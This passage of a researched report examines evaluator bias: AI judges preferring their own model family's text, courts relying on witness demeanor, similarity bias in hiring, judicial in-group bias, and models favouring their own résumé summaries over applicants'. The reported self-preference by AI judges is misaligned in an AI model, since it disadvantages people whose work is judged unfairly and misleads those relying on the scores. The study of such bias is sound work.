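Here *f* is the judge's confidence and *Y* is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The researchers calculate the error separately for each confidence level, so overconfidence at one level can't cancel out underconfidence at another. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in a group of its family's answers, but people prefer only 65% of them. The error is 0.15, and the correction lowers the judge's confidence toward 65%. The verdict changes if the confidence drops below 50%.

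This correction was the only remedy in the comparison that substantially reduced position, length and family bias together. It also raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, which had more than 50,000 comparisons each. On the two smallest, simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. The corrected judge also picks up the tastes and mistakes of the people who supplied the labels, which is a serious drawback if they are not experts.

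### Why the two main results of 2026 differ

Ansari and colleagues found that judges clearly preferred their own medical answers, while Żatuchin found almost no such preference when he reanalyzed the product, paper and film descriptions. Averaged over all models, both formulas compare how a model judges its own text with how other models judge that text, so the formulas don't explain the difference.

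The two results can be roughly compared in percentage points. Moving up one place among eight answers means beating one more of seven rivals, so the medical bias of 1.22 places equals about 17 percentage points. Żatuchin's estimate was 1.9 points, and his data rule out a preference as large as 17.

The baselines do differ. The older study always compared a model's text with a person's, which left little room for self-preference to show on the product descriptions. There was more room on the scientific abstracts, where judges chose other models' versions over the human one only 61.5% of the time. If a judge's preference for its own text multiplies the odds of choosing it by the same factor whatever the rival, a preference as strong as the medical one would have raised that figure to about 77% for the judge's own abstracts. The actual figure was 60.5%. But the assumption may be wrong, because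 a judge that could tell two models' abstracts apart side by side may barely distinguish them when each is compared with a human one.

The judges also come from different generations. In Awuni and colleagues' study, older judges compared models' answers with one another and favored answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, more than Żatuchin's estimate but well below the medical one. This suggests that both the kind of rival and the judge's generation matter, although the tasks also differed in how much the texts could disagree about facts.

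A single experiment could separate these explanations. People with relevant expertise would write a text for each item in a set of medical questions and a set of products. Models from 2024 and 2026 would each write two versions of every text, one freely and one from a fixed list of facts. Every model would judge each version against the human one and against other models' versions, with the labels removed and the pairs shown in both orders. A model outside the experiment would also rewrite a copy of each text in a common style, and independent experts would judge a sample of the pairs. Three of the five older models are open-weight, so researchers could still run them.

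If both generations favored their own text over other models' text but not over human text, the comparison with human writing would explain Żatuchin's result. If only the 2026 models showed this pattern, the judges must have changed. If the preference disappeared when all the writers used the same facts, it would come from content, and rewriting would do little to reduce it. If it remained when the facts were the same but disappeared when the style was too, it would come from wording. The experts' verdicts would show how much of the preference was justified by the quality of the texts.

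## Does a person's manner show whether they are truthful?

In experiments so far, AI judges often responded to a text's style as well as its substance. People judging whether a speaker is honest can similarly be swayed by demeanor (how the speaker looks, sounds and behaves) as well as by what the speaker says. Courts in English-speaking countries have long treated demeanor as evidence of honesty, but most experiments suggest that it is a very poor guide.

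### Why courts want to see the witness

Several rules of American procedure rest on the belief that seeing a witness helps a judge or jury decide whether to believe the testimony. Wellborn (1991), in *Demeanor*, says this belief supports the requirement that witnesses testify in person, the limits on hearsay (secondhand accounts of what someone said) and a defendant's right to confront the prosecution's witnesses. California's Evidence Code lists demeanor first among the factors that bear on a witness's truthfulness.

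Judges often tell juries to pay attention to a witness's manner. Scotland's 2021 standard directions told jurors they could consider witnesses' body language. In England and Wales, the 2020 guidance suggested that judges warn jurors not to take so many notes that they miss a witness's manner. Model directions in Canada and the Australian state of Victoria add that looks can be deceiving. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Handle with care*, point out that these directions don't explain how to assess demeanor and seem to leave it to jurors' common sense.

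Appeal courts usually accept the trial judge's view of who was honest, because only the trial judge saw the witnesses testify. In his lecture *Would you believe it?* (2022), Lord Leggatt, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, traced this deference through House of Lords rulings. One from 1919 held that a witness's hesitation, or "even the turns of an eyelid", can leave an impression that print can't reproduce. Leggatt agreed, but asked whether such impressions are reliable.

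*Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception* (Denault, 2020) cites a 2019 case in which a judge in British Columbia gave a man's testimony little weight partly because he coughed, fidgeted, scratched his neck and at times seemed nervous. When a judge misreads a witness's manner, the mistake is hard to correct, because appeal courts rarely review such findings and judges don't always have to record which cues influenced them.

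Many lawyers still share the traditional belief. Before Leggatt's lecture at a family law conference, the audience of about 200 answered a poll on whether a witness's demeanor may offer important information about honesty, and 85% said yes. The question was mild, so a yes doesn't show that anyone relied heavily on demeanor. Leggatt replied that the belief is a factual claim, which judges can't establish by pointing to centuries of practice.

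### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short statements by 16 strangers, and usually half of the statements were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment and had to decide on the spot.

People judging whether others were lying were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Average accuracy in individual studies ranged from 31% to 73%, but it varied most among studies with few judgments, and the studies with the most judgments came out close to 54%. The small advantage over guessing is real, and by a standard statistical measure it is larger than about 60%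 of the effects social psychologists study, but it is still of little use to a court that has to decide about one witness.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people judge truthfulness. In 20 comparisons, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers did no better than other people who judged the same statements. A few individuals might still be gifted at it, but there is little sign of them in Bond and DePaulo's 2008 follow-up. Leggatt reports that the gap between the most and least accurate person in a study averaged 44.38 percentage points, and chance alone would have produced 44.18.

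### What an impression of lying is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how little such an impression should change a judge's mind:

probability of a lie = (*s* × *h*) / (*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

Here *s* is the suspicion before the witness speaks, *h* is the share of lies the observer calls lies, and *f* is the share of true statements the observer calls lies. Bond and DePaulo's rates give *h* = 0.47 and *f* = 0.39.

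Suppose 300 of 1,000 witnesses are lying. An observer with average skill would call 141 of the 300 liars dishonest, along with 273 of the 700 honest witnesses. Of these 414 accusations, 141 would be correct, or 34%. An observer who thinks a witness is lying should therefore raise their suspicion only from 30% to about 34%, and one who thinks the witness is honest should lower it to about 27%.

This observer would be right about 568 of the 1,000 witnesses, while someone who believed everybody would be right about 700. The psychologist Levine stresses that accuracy depends on how many of the speakers are lying, because people identify truths correctly more often than lies. The 54% average comes from studies where about half the statements were lies, so we can't use it to predict how often a jury will be right. The calculation assumes that the laboratory rates for lies and truths hold in court,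 which defenders of live testimony dispute.

### Weak cues and honest-looking liars

Observers do poorly partly because they look for the wrong signs. In an international survey cited by Chalmers and colleagues, 72% of respondents believed that liars avoid eye contact and 65% that they often shift posture. *Cues to Deception*, a 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues, examined 158 possible cues in 120 groups of speakers. Avoiding eye contact was almost unrelated to lying, and neither fidgeting nor shifting posture was a useful sign.

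Liars tended to speak for less time, give fewer details and contradict themselves more often than people telling the truth. These differences were generally small, and a shortage of reliable cues would limit an AI lie detector as well as a human one.

Observers also seem to mistake social skill for honesty. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) found that people strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). In a study by Levine that Leggatt describes, confident, friendly and engaged speakers seemed honest and hesitant or tense ones seemed dishonest, but how honest speakers seemed was not significantly related to whether they were telling the truth.

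Levine then used earlier results to select recordings of people whose manner either matched or contradicted the truth of what they said. Observers were typically right 70% to 80% of the time when the two matched, but only 30% to 40% of the time when an honest person looked dishonest or a liar looked honest. In one experiment, US government agents trained in detecting lies judged 96% of the matched recordings correctly. But honest-looking liars fooled the most experienced agents 85% of the time. Because Levine chose the recordings for their manner, these figures show how strongly manner affects belief, but not how often it misleads people in ordinary life.

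If some people look honest whether or not they are telling the truth, jurors will tend to make the same mistake about the same witness. Combining their opinions does little to correct this, as with a panel of AI judges that share a preference.

### Would a transcript do as well?

If manner misleads more than it informs, people might judge honesty better from a written record. Wellborn cited a 1924 experiment in which two juries heard 12 witnesses in person and two others read transcripts. The juries with transcripts reached more accurate and complete findings. One major reason was that both juries that heard the witnesses believed a dishonest one who told an absurd story with extreme confidence. Wellborn concluded from this and later studies that ordinary people can't use demeanor effectively to detect lies, and that seeing it may make them less accurate.

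Four juries in a single staged case are too few to show that transcripts are better. Bond and DePaulo had more data. Across the studies they collected, people were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. In experiments that compared formats directly, people judged better from transcripts than from silent video, but there was no clear difference between transcripts, sound alone, and video with sound.

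The evidence suggests that people detect lies about as well from transcripts as from live testimony, but it doesn't show that they do better with transcripts. People were more likely to disbelieve a statement when they read it than when they saw and heard the speaker, so a court that switched to transcripts might become more suspicious without becoming more accurate.

### What jurors do with manner

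Jurors hear a whole case, while observers in laboratory studies often have little besides a person's manner to judge by. To find out what jurors use, Chalmers and colleagues analyzed the discussions of 863 mock jurors in 64 juries. Half the juries watched a film of a rape trial, and half watched a film of a trial for a stabbing outside a bar. Actors played the witnesses. The films lasted about an hour, and the juries then had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. The table shows the number of juries in which at least one person raised each topic.

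| Topic | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to lie | 29 | 27 |
| Agreement with other evidence | 19 | 31 |
| Level of detail | 18 | 21 |
| Self-contradiction or consistency | 17 | 12 |
| Body language | 23 | 25 |
| Nervousness | 15 | 12 |
| Level of emotion | 3 | 24 |

Every jury discussed the content of the testimony, often sensibly. But 48 of the 64 also discussed body language, and some jurors put great weight on it. One favored a guilty verdict purely because the accused fidgeted and kept looking to the right. Another claimed to know when a witness started lying because the witness started moving his hands.

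Jurors also drew opposite conclusions from the same performance. Some believed the woman in the rape trial because she was visibly upset, some thought she wasn't upset enough, and others suspected her of acting. She and all the other witnesses were actors following a script, so her manner could not have shown whether the events in it had happened.

The judge in the films had told the jurors to consider body language, so they might have discussed it less otherwise. The counts also don't show how much each topic affected the verdicts. Chalmers and colleagues cite more reassuring evidence from New Zealand, where researchers interviewed 575 jurors from 48 real trials and found that most had judged credibility carefully from the content of the evidence. But jurors describing their reasoning afterwards may leave out a reaction to someone's hands or eyes, or may not have noticed it.

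### Whom observers misread

People whose normal behavior fits the popular picture of a liar are at a particular disadvantage. Chalmers and colleagues note that members of some minority groups avoid eye contact as a mark of respect. Some may also be especially nervous in court because they fear being judged by a negative stereotype. Beliefs about eye contact differ too. In the international survey, respondents in Middle Eastern countries such as the United Arab Emirates were less likely to associate looking away with lying.

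When a witness speaks through an interpreter, the jury watches the witness's face but hears the interpreter's tone, pauses and choice of words. A delay before an answer may be only the time that translation takes. The interpreter can also change how confident the witness seems by tidying up a hesitant reply or hesitating over a clear one.

Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults about an envelope of money, which all of them truthfully denied taking. Each of 713 online participants watched one interview and rated how deceptive the speaker seemed on a scale from 2 to 12. On average, they rated autistic speakers 0.86 points more deceptive than non-autistic speakers (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33).

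The researchers expected eye contact and fidgeting to explain the gap, but they found no significant difference between the groups in either. Trainee psychologists who didn't know the diagnoses still rated the autistic speakers as more likely to be autistic, so the groups came across differently in some way. Part of the gap could have another cause, because all the non-autistic speakers were university students and the autistic speakers came from a wider pool.

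When Lim and colleagues asked participants to rate the speaker again, supposing that the speaker was autistic, the gap fell to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. An innocent explanation for unusual behavior therefore seems to reduce suspicion. Context may also matter. An earlier study by Maras and colleagues found no difference in credibility between autistic and non-autistic witnesses who described a simulated first-aid event and had no obvious reason to lie.

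Video can put autistic people at a disadvantage outside court too. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study of job interviews with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic candidates. Observers found the non-autistic candidates more confident and better at communicating when watching them than when reading a transcript. The autistic candidates gained no such advantage, which is a reason for caution about AI systems that score recorded interviews.

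Trauma can affect how a witness behaves and the story they tell. In an experiment by Ellison and Munro, described by Chalmers and colleagues, mock jurors saw an actor give the same account of a rape either calmly or in visible distress. Distress made most jurors more inclined to believe her, and some called the calm version "cold" or "calculating". But survivors may seem calm because they are suppressing their feelings to avoid being overwhelmed.

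Survivors' memories are also often fragmentary, so a juror who expects a full and orderly account may doubt a true one. But the Scottish jurors sometimes suspected the woman in the rape trial because she remembered so much, reasoning that a traumatized person would have been vaguer.

### The case for live testimony

Those who defend judging truthfulness by demeanor object that laboratory lies are usually trivial, and that a liar who faces prison should feel more fear and find it harder to hide. Experiments that varied speakers' motivation give this some support, as observers were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers had a reason to be convincing. But Bond and DePaulo found no such advantage when they compared results across studies, and Chalmers and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which accuracy varied little between low and high stakes.

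High stakes can also make honest people look less honest. Observers watching silent video believed 54% of the statements by speakers with no special reason to be convincing, and 47% of those by speakers with one. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the fear of not being believed makes people resemble the stereotype of a liar whether or not they are lying. An innocent defendant has good reason to feel that fear. Higher stakes don't clearly make manner more informative, though the question isn't fully settled because researchers can't threaten participants with prison.

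Jurors at a trial also have other evidence, cross-examination and a chance to talk the case over, which people in a laboratory don't. These probably help jurors find lies, mostly by giving them more facts to compare, but Wellborn doubted that they make demeanor any easier to read. In experiments, suspicious questioning made honest people seem deceptive. This is called the "Othello error," after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's distress at a false accusation as proof of guilt. Lawyers also coach witnesses on how to behave, which further weakens any link between manner and honesty.

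A more modest defense is that manner can prompt a useful question. If a witness hesitates over a date, a lawyer can ask about it and check the answer against a phone record. If the hesitation meant nothing, it does little harm, because the lawyer relies on the record. Similarly, according to Bond and DePaulo, people report that they usually discover everyday lies through physical evidence or other people, often days or months later.

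Even so, people whom a biased observer finds suspicious would have to answer more questions. Anyone can misremember a date, so a lawyer who checks only the nervous witnesses will find errors only in their testimony. Relying on manner is easiest to defend if lawyers check the important facts for every witness and use manner only to decide where to look further.

Live hearings also serve dignity. A parent who could lose custody of a child may reasonably want to speak in person to whoever will decide, even if a decision based only on documents would be just as accurate. This is a strong reason to let people appear, but not to treat their fidgeting as evidence. Believing that demeanor reveals lies can even work against dignity. In 2012 Canada's Supreme Court held that a judge may sometimes order a witness to remove a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes visible, so that the court can see her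 face. Leggatt cites a later experiment in which observers detected lies at least as accurately when the speakers wore niqabs, although other researchers have criticized its methods.

A court could keep live testimony and tell jurors not to rely on manner. Chalmers and colleagues recommend directions that explain why eye contact and similar cues are unreliable, preferably given at the start of the trial, before jurors have formed an impression. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In one experiment, mock jurors who had learned that victims react to trauma in different ways talked less about the complainant's emotions. In another, conducted online with written materials, a direction about trauma made jurors find complainants less credible, whatever emotion they showed.

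## Do human evaluators favor people like themselves?

Evaluators may misjudge people whose manners are unfamiliar, as when a juror distrusts a witness for looking away, and they can also give people extra credit for seeming familiar. Psychologists have shown many times that people prefer strangers who resemble them. It is less certain that this preference changes who gets a job or goes to prison, and the largest study of courts found almost no favoritism.

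### Agreement and liking

Similarity-attraction is the tendency to like people one sees as similar to oneself and to rate them higher. The psychologist Donn Byrne devised the standard test in the early 1960s. Participants fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes and later read one supposedly completed by another student. The experimenter actually chooses that student's answers to match the participant's on many topics or on few. In *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, a study of this type, participants judged the other student's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they would like the student and would like to work with him or her. The sum of these two ratings, from 2 to 14, measured attraction.

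Liking someone can affect how people judge that person's performance. In another early experiment, participants watched a stranger do a task in which each wrong answer supposedly brought an electric shock. The stranger was working with the experimenters and performed the same way for every participant. Participants who thought the stranger shared their attitudes rated the performance higher.

Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field studies. They separated actual similarity, measured by comparing two people directly, from perceived similarity, which is how alike one of them thinks they are. The correlation with attraction was 0.47 for actual similarity and 0.39 for perceived similarity. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in attraction associated with each, about 22%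 and 15%.

Both are large effects for social psychology, but evaluating a stranger on paper is unusual. A participant who knows only a few of someone's opinions has little else to judge them by. Agreement may matter less after even a short conversation. At a speed-dating event where people met about 12 others for four minutes each, perceived similarity predicted romantic liking but actual similarity did not. Perceived similarity is also hard to interpret, because people who like someone may then assume that they have a lot in common.

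*A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) compares the two main explanations for the effect. Byrne's explanation is that agreement is rewarding, and people associate the good feeling with the person who agrees with them. The other is that people treat agreement as information about a person. They usually think their own opinions are sensible, so they infer that someone who shares them is sensible too. An employer could likewise prefer similar applicants because they are pleasant company or because they seem likely to do the job well.

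### Cultural matching in hiring

In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) looked for both motives in investment banks, law firms and consulting firms that recruit at elite US universities. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry. She then drew on nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm, where she attended the meetings to decide whom to hire and questioned interviewers after they had met candidates. She could not sit in on the job interviews.

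The interviewers in Rivera's study were mostly bankers, lawyers and consultants who had little training in interviewing and might later work alongside the people they chose. Their firms told them to assess "fit," which in practice meant how closely a candidate's hobbies, experiences and self-presentation resembled those of people already at the firm. Rivera calls this process cultural matching. When she asked the 120 interviewers to rank their criteria, 72 put fit first, ahead of analytical thinking and communication.

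Firms differed in what they counted as a match. Rivera used invented applicants to prompt discussion, and one of them, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and rowing on his résumé. A manager at a law firm that thought of itself as "scrappy" rejected him because of those sports, even though his grades met the firm's minimum and he had relevant work experience. A manager at a more patrician investment bank picked him and expected the sports to help him get along on the trading floor.

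Much of this preference was a matter of personal taste. Employees worked more than 65 hours a week and often traveled together, and they wanted colleagues they would enjoy being around. About four fifths of interviewers used some version of the "airplane test," asking themselves whether they would want to be stuck in an airport with the candidate. They said that similar colleagues made long weeks more fun but not necessarily more productive.

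Firms also favored people who fitted in, hoping they would stay longer than most recruits, who left within four years. Interviewers treated their own success as evidence of what makes a good employee, a habit Rivera calls "looking-glass merit." One consultant, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes among the fictional applicants first and second, and declined to interview others with higher grades, more prestigious schools and relevant experience. A consulting director said that even in interviews built around a business problem, interviewers who were quick at math wanted to hire people with the same skill, and intuitive thinkers wanted to hire other intuitive thinkers.

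Rivera's data can't show how much of the preference is taste and how much is belief. She identified three ways interviewers used similarity: to follow company policy, to judge ability and as a source of excitement about a candidate. At least 94 of the 120 interviewers used each one. The motives also influenced each other. One banker said that when he was getting on well with a candidate, he skipped the numerical questions so he wouldn't have to see the candidate struggle.

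A belief that similar people perform better could be partly right, because an evaluator may know more about a familiar background. A banker who had gone to Yale knew that a major that sounded easy was one of the most competitive there, and gave an applicant credit for it. Lending is a better test because banks find out who repays. Fisman and colleagues found that when Indian loan officers and their clients belonged to the same group, banks offered more credit and clients repaid more reliably. If the officers had simply been favoring their own group, they would have accepted worse risks and repayment should have fallen. Rivera had no comparable record of how well the firms' recruits performed, so her study can't show whether the firms hired better employees by relying on looking-glass merit.

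Statistical studies of job interviews have mostly looked at sex and race, which are easier to record than hobbies. Rivera cites a 2011 review by Huffcutt that found positive, negative, and null effects of sharing the interviewer's sex or race. At the firm where she worked, most interviewers were white or male, but it hired women and minority applicants at higher rates than male and white ones. Interviewers can evidently look for people with familiar tastes without favoring their own sex or race.

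The evidence for cultural matching comes mostly from interviewers' own accounts of their decisions. An interviewer may decide to hire a candidate first, then look for common ground and remember it as the reason. But the interviewers had little incentive to exaggerate, since many were admitting to something that looks unprofessional.

Interviewers seemed to give fit less weight when interviews were more structured. In law firms, where the interview was an informal conversation, 75% of interviewers ranked fit first. The figure was 65% in banks, which added some basic financial questions, and 40% in consulting firms, which gave candidates a business problem to solve for 20 to 30 minutes. The social demands of the work don't explain this order, because new consultants spent the most time with teams and clients and new lawyers spent the least. But the three industries differ in other ways, so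 the interview format may not be the only cause.

### Judges who draw their cases at random

Courts allow a more rigorous test than firms do, because many of them assign cases to judges more or less by chance. Economists use this to look for in-group bias, meaning more favorable decisions toward members of the decision-maker's own group. It isn't enough to show that female judges acquit women more often than men, since women may face weaker cases and male judges may do the same. Researchers therefore compare two gaps. For judges and defendants from groups A and B,

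in-group bias = (A judges' rate − B judges' rate, for A defendants) − (A judges' rate − B judges' rate, for B defendants)

The rate here is the share of defendants who get the better outcome, such as an acquittal. Each gap compares different judges on similar cases, so the strength of the cases cancels out. Subtracting one gap from the other removes any general difference in leniency between the two groups of judges. Żatuchin's own-model premium uses the same idea.

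The best-known example of strong favoritism comes from Israeli small claims courts. Shayo and Zussman (2011), in *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism*, studied cases from 2000 to 2004 that were assigned to Arab or Jewish judges effectively at random. A claim was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge and plaintiff had the same ethnicity. The bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the preceding year.

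Lawyers select jurors from a pool of citizens, and the racial makeup of that pool varies by chance. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this variation to study verdicts in more than 700 felony cases in two Florida counties from 2000 to 2010 (Queen Mary University of London, *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more*). A typical pool had 27 people, six of whom became jurors. Juries chosen from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member.

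That change is surprisingly large. If lawyers picked at random, a lone Black member of a 27-person pool would end up on the jury only about 22% of the time, so that person's vote can't easily account for the whole effect. Having a Black candidate in the pool may also change which other people the lawyers select. The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few trials.

### Five million cases in India

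*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) covers a much larger sample of more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The court records did not give anyone's gender or religion, so the researchers trained a program to infer both from names, with over 97% accuracy. They then compared defendants who faced the same type of charge in the same court and month but were assigned different judges.

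Male judges acquitted female defendants 0.7 percentage points less often than female judges did, and male defendants 0.6 points less often. The bias toward one's own gender was therefore 0.1 points, compared with an overall acquittal rate of about 18%. The bias toward one's own religion, measured by comparing Muslims with non-Muslims, was also close to zero. For both, the researchers could rule out a bias of more than 0.6 points with 95% confidence. Judges also did not decide cases faster when the defendant belonged to their own group.

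Caste was harder to study because names identify it less reliably, so the researchers looked at judges and defendants with the same last name. They found no effect for common names such as Kumar and Singh, which people from many castes share. For rare names, a match raised the chance of acquittal by about 3 percentage points. People with the same rare name are more likely to share a caste, but they are also more likely to be relatives, so the effect may be partly nepotism. Few defendants benefit, because few have a judge with the same rare name.

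The comparison can't detect a prejudice that all judges share. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally harsh toward Muslim defendants, the two gaps would be the same and the measured bias would be zero. Ash and colleagues note this and add that unfairness could also enter earlier, when police decide whom to arrest. Their result is strong evidence that judges don't favor defendants of their own gender or religion, but it isn't evidence that the courts treat everyone equally.

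### Harsher on their own

Depew, Eren and Mocan (2016), in *Judges, Juveniles and In-group Bias*, found the reverse of favoritism in Louisiana's juvenile courts. They used records from 1996 to 2012 for young people appearing before a judge for the first time, excluding the most serious crimes, for which the law fixes the sentence. Both black and white juveniles were more likely to be incarcerated, rather than put on probation, when the judge was of their own race. *Unexpected bias*, a law blog's summary of press coverage of the study, puts the difference at 20% for incarceration and 14% for sentence length.

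The same judge usually decides both guilt and punishment, so a judge who was lenient toward one group when deciding guilt would be left to sentence only that group's worst offenders. To avoid this selection problem, Depew and colleagues kept only cases in which the juvenile had apparently admitted the offense or not contested it.

One explanation is the black sheep effect, in which people punish a member of their own group more severely for breaking its rules. Laboratory evidence is mixed, with participants harsher on their own group's offenders in some experiments and more lenient in others. The effect is more likely to appear in the Louisiana juvenile cases than in an Israeli small claims court, because most of the juveniles had admitted wrongdoing, whereas a plaintiff with a disputed bill has done nothing to disgrace their group.

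The researchers also suggest that judges may be protecting victims of their own race. In US survey data from 2012 and 2013, the offender was Black for 62% of Black victims and white for 56% of white victims. A judge who cared most about victims of the same race would then be harder on offenders of that race too. This would still be in-group bias, but in favor of the victim. A third possibility is that judges can better tell which young people of their own race are likely to reoffend, much as the Indian loan officers seemed to know who would repay. The data don't show which explanation is right.

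Juvenile court judges aren't always harsher toward defendants from their own group. *Judicial Gender Match in Juvenile Courts*, by Eren, Hjalmarsson and Ozturk, also used near-random assignment in a southern US state. Compared with male judges, female judges were 18% less likely to incarcerate girls than boys. If the black sheep effect explains the Louisiana result, it does not seem to apply to gender.

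### Why the court results differ

The most common explanation is salience, or how prominent the group is in the decision-maker's mind. Ethnicity was hard to ignore in Israel during a violent conflict, and race has long been prominent in American criminal justice. A judge in an ordinary Indian theft case may notice the defendant's class or education more than their religion.

The Indian data give this explanation only limited support. Ash and colleagues looked at four situations in which they expected gender or religion to stand out. They found no added bias in crimes against women, or when the victim and defendant differed in gender or in religion. During Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting, religious bias rose by 1.9 percentage points (*p* = 0.09). With four independent tests, however, the chance that at least one will reach that level by luck is about one in three. Ash and colleagues (2025)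 give the idea less weight in the published abstract, where they report no gender or religious bias even when identity may be especially salient.

A later Israeli study, *Conflict and the persistence of ethnic bias* (Shayo and Zussman, 2017), found no general decline in judges' bias between the conflict of 2000 to 2004 and the calmer years from 2007 to 2010. A decline would be expected if current violence caused the bias. The bias remained stronger in places that had seen more violence, but a judge's personal exposure to violence did not seem to be the reason. Conflict may therefore have a lasting effect on local relations that a measure of day-to-day salience would miss.

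Incentives may matter too. An Indian judge gains nothing from a conviction or an acquittal. A loan officer, however, benefits from a loan that goes well, and an interviewer at a law firm has to work with the person hired. Ash and colleagues note that Indian teachers grading exams, who also had no stake in the result, showed no hostility toward students of other castes.

Some of the disagreement may come from which studies get published. Ash and colleagues collected nine earlier studies of in-group bias that used random assignment of judges or juries. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, and many results were barely statistically significant, as one would expect if researchers or journals had dropped null results. They estimated that a weak positive result was only 3% as likely to be published as a significant one. Correcting for this reduced the average bias from 0.24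 standard deviations to 0.046. At the Indian acquittal rate, the bias would fall from about 9 percentage points to just under 2.

Nine studies are too few for a firm correction, and researchers may have chosen to study places where they had reason to expect bias. But the sample sizes also support a lower estimate. The largest of the nine studies, by Lim and colleagues, covered about 250,000 cases in Texas and found no gender bias and only marginal racial bias. Judges' typical in-group bias is probably a good deal smaller than the famous results suggest, with exceptions such as Israel.

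### How AI favoritism is different

An AI judge has no race, hometown or college sport, and it won't have to work with the applicant it picks. The wish for good company, which explained much of the favoritism in Rivera's firms, therefore has no obvious counterpart in AI judges. The court studies are also a poor guide to how a GPT model will treat a GPT answer. Sharing a developer isn't the same as belonging to an ethnic group with a history of conflict, and naming the author has not consistently made AI judges more biased.

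Looking-glass merit has a closer parallel in AI evaluators, because it doesn't depend on affection or loyalty. A consultant who succeeded by being intuitive thinks the job requires intuition. A model may likewise grade by the standard it learned to write by. In both cases, the evaluator applies one standard to everybody, but that standard happens to suit work like its own.

This may be why structured evaluation is a limited remedy for both. Consulting firms relied less on fit than law firms did, but their interviewers still preferred candidates who solved problems the way they themselves did. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, the rubric barely changed self-preference. A list of criteria specifies what to assess but not what a good answer looks like.

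An AI judge is easier to test for favoritism than a human one. A defendant appears before one judge on one occasion, so Ash and colleagues needed millions of different cases to measure a small bias. A researcher can give a model the same application a thousand times and change only the wording or the name. The researcher can also give it to several models, although comparing their judgments, like comparing those of the judges in the Indian study, can't reveal preferences they all share.

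The consequences for an applicant also depend on how much evaluators differ. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, and half of all evaluators dislike the person's style. If each employer uses a different human interviewer and their tastes are independent, the chance that all ten will dislike it is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same model with similar instructions, the chance is 1 in 2. The average evaluator is no more biased in the second case, but an applicant whose style the model dislikes is at a disadvantage with all ten employers. Blake, by contrast, lost his chance at one firm and gained one at another because of the same three sports.

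Human evaluators' tastes aren't independent of one another. The elite firms all recruited at prestigious universities, and an applicant with no impressive hobbies would have struggled at most of them, though Rivera found one lawyer whose firm preferred people without outside interests. Different models' preferences aren't independent either, as their shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions showed, so employers who bought screening tools from different developers might still turn away the same people.

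## Résumés and job interviews

Many applicants now use a language model to polish their résumés, and many employers use one to screen them. If the screening model scores model-written text higher, two people with the same work history can get different results because only one used a chatbot. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) is the most widely reported test of this.

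### One applicant, two summaries

The researchers took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written on the site LiveCareer before generative AI was common. Each had a summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models read each résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The researchers left the job history alone, because a model might have invented some of it.

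Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's and named the stronger candidate. It saw only the two summaries, in random order, and the prompt did not name a job. Applicants or employers could plausibly have used seven of the models at the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The other two were small Llama models, which the researchers included to see whether the preference depended on model size.

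The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed no preference for its own summaries, and the one with 3 billion showed a slight preference. Among the seven larger models, Mistral 7B had a bias of 28% after the researchers adjusted for writing quality, and the other six had biases of 67% to 82%.

### What "82% bias" means

These percentages are easy to misread. They measure the gap between two selection rates:

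bias = (share of choices for the model's summary) − (share of choices for the applicant's summary)

The two shares add up to 100%, so GPT-4o's bias of 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. With a bias of 67%, the shares would be about 83% and 17%. A judge with no preference would choose each summary half the time and have a bias of zero.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, misread the figures as showing that judges chose their own résumés 67% to 82% of the time. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, in its summary *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), calls them "self-preference rates," which could lead readers to the same mistake. Both descriptions make the effect look smaller than it was, because a judge that chose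 its own résumé summary 82% of the time would have a bias of only 64%.

The 91% is an estimate for two summaries of equal measured quality. It comes from a regression in which a coefficient *β* stands for the advantage of being the judge's own text:

bias = *e*^*β* / (1 + *e*^*β*) − 1 / (1 + *e*^*β*)

For GPT-4o, *β* was 2.305 and *e*^*β* is about 10. Its own summary therefore had odds of ten to one, or 10/11 against 1/11.

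### Were the models' summaries better?

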